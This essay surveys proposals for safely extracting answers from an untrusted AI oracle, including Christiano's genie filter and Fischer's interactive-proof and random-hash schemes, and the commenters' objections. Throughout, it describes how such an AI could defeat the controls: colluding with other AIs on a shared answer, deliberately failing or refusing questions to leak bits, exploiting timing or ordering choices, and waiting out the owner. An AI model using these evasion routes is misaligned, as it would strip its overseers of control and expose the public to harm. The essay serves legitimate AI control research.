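Christiano replied that he would happily let the genies talk to one another. A genie that fails on purpose suffers the worst outcome it can imagine, and nothing the others do later makes up for it. He thought building a friendly AI would be much harder than building one with suitable preferences. For example, an AI of the second kind might want someone to press a reward button before a punishment button and care about nothing after that.

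Most of the dispute was about the assumption that each genie would put its own freedom first. A commenter called jimrandomh accepted that such genies would not cooperate, but doubted that a real AI would have that preference. If it controlled the world, it might be able to undo its punishment in some way the owner hadn't foreseen. Another commenter, nshepperd, described a bargain between AIs with different goals, such as making paperclips and making staples. They all withhold harmless proofs until the owner gets one carrying a dangerous message, which leads someone to release an AI that serves all their goals a little. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if the AIs valued the bargain more than their own release.

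The genies could aim for the same proof without negotiating. As jsteinhardt pointed out, they could all follow a rule of their own, such as choosing the first proof in dictionary order that contains a harmful message. Every genie whose question excludes that proof would then fail, and the owner's search would lead to it.

About two years after the post, Wei Dai asked whether genies might commit to cooperating before they know who will win and who will lose. In the modulo-17 example, such a commitment doesn't raise their average chance of destruction. The owner destroys one genie for each digit that turns out to be 1. The answers 0011 and 1100 both contain two 1s, so each run destroys two of its six genies. A genie that doesn't yet know its question therefore has a one-in-three chance of destruction either way. Only a genie that already has a question it can answer loses by keeping to the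 agreement, and the scheme relies on that genie breaking the agreement.

Christiano replied, "This scheme doesn't work." He had already added a note to the post about the gap in his argument: he needed a way to prove that a rational agent will do a particular thing, and he had none. For example, he could not rule out that an AI that wants its reward button pressed would hold back because it suspects it is in a simulation and that someone will press the real button only if it holds back.

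### Asking for a proof that nothing comes earlier

Another commenter, Oscar_Cunningham, suggested replacing the series of questions with a single question. The AI would send a solution and a proof that no shorter solution exists. The filter would check both and print only the solution.

This would make uniqueness depend on soundness, because no genie can prove a false claim. The proof would also have to deal with ties. If a theorem has 1,000 shortest proofs, showing that a proof is among the shortest leaves the genie about 10 bits of freedom in choosing which one to give.

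Christiano answered that he wanted to assume a clever genie but not an omniscient one. He expected that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could find the shortest proof, let alone prove that it was the shortest. He wrote that there is probably no proof of minimality short enough for an arbiter to check, however clever the genie is. The barrier for NP-complete problems gives a general reason to share his doubt.

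### Making the AI prove each "no"

In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, Simon Fischer (2022) proposed a way to check an AI's "no" answer without reading a long proof. He hoped to use a hostile AI for a pivotal act, an action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The AI would search for things people can specify mathematically, such as software or perhaps molecular machines.

Fischer's AI sits in a box and exchanges messages only with a verifier whose coin tosses it cannot see. Only the verifier's conclusion leaves the box. The verifier finds the length of the shortest valid answer, then its digits, by asking questions such as "Is there an answer of this length that begins with 0?" The AI proves a "yes" by sending the verifier such an answer, and a "no" by giving an interactive proof that none exists. Such proofs are always possible, by the theorem IP = PSPACE.

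Each question can now end in a proved "yes", a proved "no", or no proof. In the modulo-17 example, an AI that prefers 12 must first prove that no non-square starts with 0. This proof will almost certainly fail, because 0011 is a non-square. The AI can stop the process there, but it cannot make the process output 12.

The guarantee still holds over many questions. Each binary digit is either 0 or 1, so one question per digit is enough. A 10,000-digit answer takes about 10,000 questions, plus roughly 14 to find its length by repeated halving. If each proof has a one-in-a-trillion chance of misleading the verifier, the chance of any error is about one in a hundred million.

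This is a large improvement over Christiano's scheme. Soundness covers every prover, so it no longer matters what the AI wants, whether it fears punishment, or whether it has an agreement with other AIs. Fischer's proposal amounts to a pseudodeterministic proof with many rounds.

It also resolves half of Christiano's doubt about minimality, because the verifier no longer has to read a proof that may be too long. But the AI must still find out that no earlier answer exists before it can prove that none does, and this may be impossible for any AI when the answer is the shortest proof of a deep theorem.

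### The unknown cost to the AI

Fischer did not know how much work the protocol would add beyond solving the problem itself. He noted that polynomial memory is enough for the prover, but called this "not much of an upper limit". If the extra work were too great, the approach might be useless, or it might slow down a careful team while less careful ones went ahead.

Research on satisfiability gives some idea of how much computation interactive proofs require. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) estimate in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the textbook prover could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes, even at ten million assignments per second. They built a protocol around the Davis–Putnam procedure, a 1960s method that eliminates one variable at a time. Their prover handled more than 50 variables and was slower than the procedure by a nearly constant factor.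 But a modern solver was about 100,000 times faster than their prover on the same formulas.

A newer protocol, presented in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), narrows the gap. It starts from a refutation that an ordinary solver has already produced. In tests on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables, it finished all but 16 within an hour. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional checker.

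This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. The protocol needs two provers that cannot pass information to each other while the verifier questions them. It tolerates provers that agree on a strategy in advance, so the silent cooperation that Yudkowsky described would not be enough to break it. But soundness fails if one prover learns what the verifier asked the other, and the verifier cannot confirm that they are separate. Czerner and colleagues therefore write that such protocols can provide safety but are unsuitable when security is needed. Their test program also skips the check that the prover's data has the right format. The factor of 150 is thus the overhead of guarding against faulty solvers, and guarding against a hostile one would add to it.

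Fischer's questions would also produce much larger formulas. Asking whether any valid 10,000-digit proof begins with certain digits leaves thousands of digits unknown, and each needs at least one variable. The refutation can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, and the prover has to work through all of it.

### Random constraints in place of an order

Christiano's post also describes a shortcut that needs far fewer questions, about 80 for a proof a trillion digits long. The owner first finds the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. The owner then adds random constraints, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs, and uses about 40 more questions to find how many constraints leave just one proof. The last genie sends that proof through the filter.

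Here is how three such constraints might reduce the eight non-squares modulo 17 to one:

| Constraint on the four binary digits | Answers left |
|---|---|
| none | 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12, 14 |
| first and third are equal | 5, 10, 11, 14 |
| second and fourth differ | 11, 14 |
| first and fourth are equal | 11 |

As in Valiant and Vazirani's method, the remaining answer depends on the random constraints, so 11 is not canonical. But if only one answer is left, the genie cannot choose which one to give.

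Uniqueness again depends on what the genies want, because the owner learns the number of constraints from how many the genies manage to satisfy. Suppose a theorem has 2⁶⁰ proofs of the chosen length that the genies can find. If every genie does its best, the search ends at about 60 constraints. If all of them deliberately fail whenever there are more than 40, the owner settles on 40, and the last genie can choose among about 2²⁰ proofs.

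### Keeping one answer in 2⁴⁰

Fischer returned to random constraints in *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024). There, the owner only needs the constraints to rule out every dangerous answer, not to leave exactly one answer.

Some of the answers that meet the owner's stated requirements may be dangerous. The owner picks a random hash function that sorts all possible answers evenly into m groups, and accepts only answers that meet the requirements and fall into group 0. A program can check both conditions. The method needs m to be much larger than the number of dangerous answers that meet the requirements, but smaller than the total number of answers that meet them.

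Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ acceptable answers, of which 2²⁰ are dangerous, and m is 2⁴⁰:

- About 2⁶⁰/2⁴⁰ = 2²⁰ acceptable answers should remain, or roughly a million.
- The expected number of dangerous answers that remain is 2²⁰/2⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰. The chance that there are any is therefore at most about one in a million.
- By Fischer's bound, the chance that no acceptable answer remains is less than m/|S|, which is also 2⁻²⁰.

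An all-powerful AI gains nothing from knowing the hash function if the group contains no dangerous answer. But it can still choose among the ordinary answers, and an accomplice could read a message of up to 20 bits from its choice. Keeping one answer in 2⁶⁰ would leave about one on average, but might well leave none.

The constraint makes the AI's task harder. An AI that can only produce acceptable answers one after another, without regard to their group, would have to produce about a trillion before one satisfied the constraint. Fischer suggests that a smaller m may be enough for an AI of limited ability, because the constraint only has to make dangerous answers too hard for that AI to find, not eliminate them all.

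The owner also has to choose m without knowing the size of either set. Fischer expects a wide range of values to work and suggests estimating the number of acceptable answers from similar, easier problems. If no answer comes back, the owner may be tempted to lower m. An AI can then get a dangerous answer through by staying silent until m has fallen to 2²⁰, when about one such answer should pass. Fischer advises comparing several different AIs to detect this, but notes that they might all follow the same strategy.

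### How rare are dangerous answers?

The calculation depends on the assumption that dangerous answers are rare. Fischer argues that taking over the world is very difficult, so a plan that does this and also meets the owner's requirements must be extremely unusual. He expects the method to work against elaborate back doors in software because they, too, should be very rare among the programs that meet a specification.

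Gwern, a commenter, replied that the greater danger lies in what an answer leaves out. In his example, an owner asks for a plan to cure cancer and gets one that runs on rented cloud computers. The plan contains nothing malicious, and repeated requests produce much the same plan, but it never mentions changing the default password on a database. Outsiders find the database within hours and copy the AI, and soon thousands of people are running it without safeguards. Gwern argued that security takes deliberate work, so most plans made without that work are insecure.

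Fischer mostly accepted the distinction but thought his method still achieved a lot. If the AI has not selected the answer for some hidden purpose, the owner no longer faces a superintelligent adversary, only accidents and human attackers. An owner could prevent the leak in Gwern's example by keeping the AI's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on another machine. He added that the method is suitable only when most acceptable answers would achieve the goal safely. If someone asks an AI that runs a factory to make 10³⁰ paperclips, even a randomly chosen plan will be disastrous.

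Gwern then argued that even one bit of choice could matter if the AI used it to pick the less secure of two common databases. Another commenter answered that an AI with two answers left can only choose between those two complete answers, which were left by chance, so it can't freely set individual details. If half of all acceptable plans use the weaker database, a single remaining plan has a 50% chance of using it. With two plans left, the AI can find one that uses it 75% of the time, and with a million, it almost always can. The remaining choice therefore matters a great deal when a harmful feature is common, but little when it is very rare.

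Harmful features may be common in answers for the most ambitious uses. One commenter highly doubted that dangerous answers are rare for anything close to a pivotal act, because most such acts involve technology that could easily take over the world. Another thought the method could make it fairly safe to ask for a proof of a theorem, but said such proofs would not be a pivotal act.

### Refusal as a message

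Even with a perfect pseudodeterministic proof, the AI can still refuse to answer, so it can send up to k bits over k questions by choosing which ones to refuse. In a 2022 post, Fischer calls strategic refusal a potentially fatal obstacle to his plan.

Suppose an owner will ask for designs A, B and C in turn and build the first one that arrives. Each design is canonical, so the AI cannot alter any of them. But it can make the owner build C by refusing A and B. It can also refuse all three, so it has four outcomes to choose from, or two bits.

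Lucius, a commenter on the 2024 post, asked whether an AI could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". Delivering a kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions. Fischer agreed, and thought the risk could be much worse if the AI tricks people into asking many questions, asking different ones, or loosening the safety constraint.

How the owner extracts an answer can add to this freedom. If an AI can stop a 10,000-question process at any point, and people see how far it got, the AI can choose among 10,001 outcomes, or about 13.3 bits. The owner can reduce this to one bit by having the verifier release only complete answers.

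*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests that the owner stop using an AI that seems to be holding back, or try other AIs on problems of varying difficulty. These remedies work only if people can predict which problems an AI should be able to solve, because an AI that can't solve a problem looks the same as one that refuses to. New AIs might also cooperate with the ones they replace, which was also an objection to Christiano's scheme.

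The owner can also commit in advance to which question will follow each possible result. The AI can still choose its path through the plan, but people can examine the paths before asking the first question. Ten questions give at most 1,024 paths, and forty give up to about a trillion. Fischer worries that nobody may be able to write such a plan for a goal as ambitious as his.

### Timing and the choice of order

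The time an answer arrives can also carry information. If people can see the second in which the AI replied during a ten-minute period, the AI can choose among 600 times and so convey about 9.2 bits. Christiano's filter therefore accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten. Fischer likewise treats a late answer as a refusal and delays an early one. This prevents the AI from sending information through timing if the clock controls everything that leaves the box. The box must also have no other leaks, such as a flaw that lets the AI break into the computer around it.

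Whoever chooses the ordering also determines which answer is canonical. For the non-squares modulo 17, counting up gives 3 and counting down gives 14. Someone who can order the numbers freely can put any of the eight non-squares first, which restores all three bits of selection freedom. An alphabet of 64 symbols can be arranged in 64! ways for a dictionary order, so whoever arranges it could have up to 296 bits of choice over which proof comes first, if the theorem has enough proofs of the shortest length.

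The owner should therefore choose the order without the AI's help, preferably before anyone knows the valid answers. A plain convention such as numerical order leaves little room for manipulation, but a complicated specification contains many conventions that someone has to choose. Fischer also mentions asking the oracle for better interactive proof protocols. An owner who adopted one would make an AI's answer part of the verifier, so the question would have to define the required soundness exactly.

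### When the canonical answer is harmful

The canonical answer may be dangerous even though nobody selected it for being dangerous. Christiano acknowledged in 2010 that "maybe almost all cancer cures also wipe out humanity". If so, a random valid cure is almost certainly lethal, and the canonical cure probably is too.

Taking the shortest answer may make things worse. The shortest plan that meets a specification omits every precaution that the specification doesn't require, such as the database password in Gwern's example. A random draw doesn't favour short answers. In the example where 2²⁰ of the 2⁶⁰ acceptable answers are dangerous, a random one has only a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of being dangerous. The first answer in a fixed order is either dangerous or not, so that probability doesn't apply to it, and asking again produces the same answer.

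People can examine the answer before using it, if they can understand it. For software and AI designs, Fischer suggests restricting the search to designs that people can interpret. The oracle would then have no chance to choose a malicious design, but he warns that a design could still be unsafe in the usual ways that programs optimised for a stated goal can be. His suggestion also assumes that someone can define interpretability mathematically.
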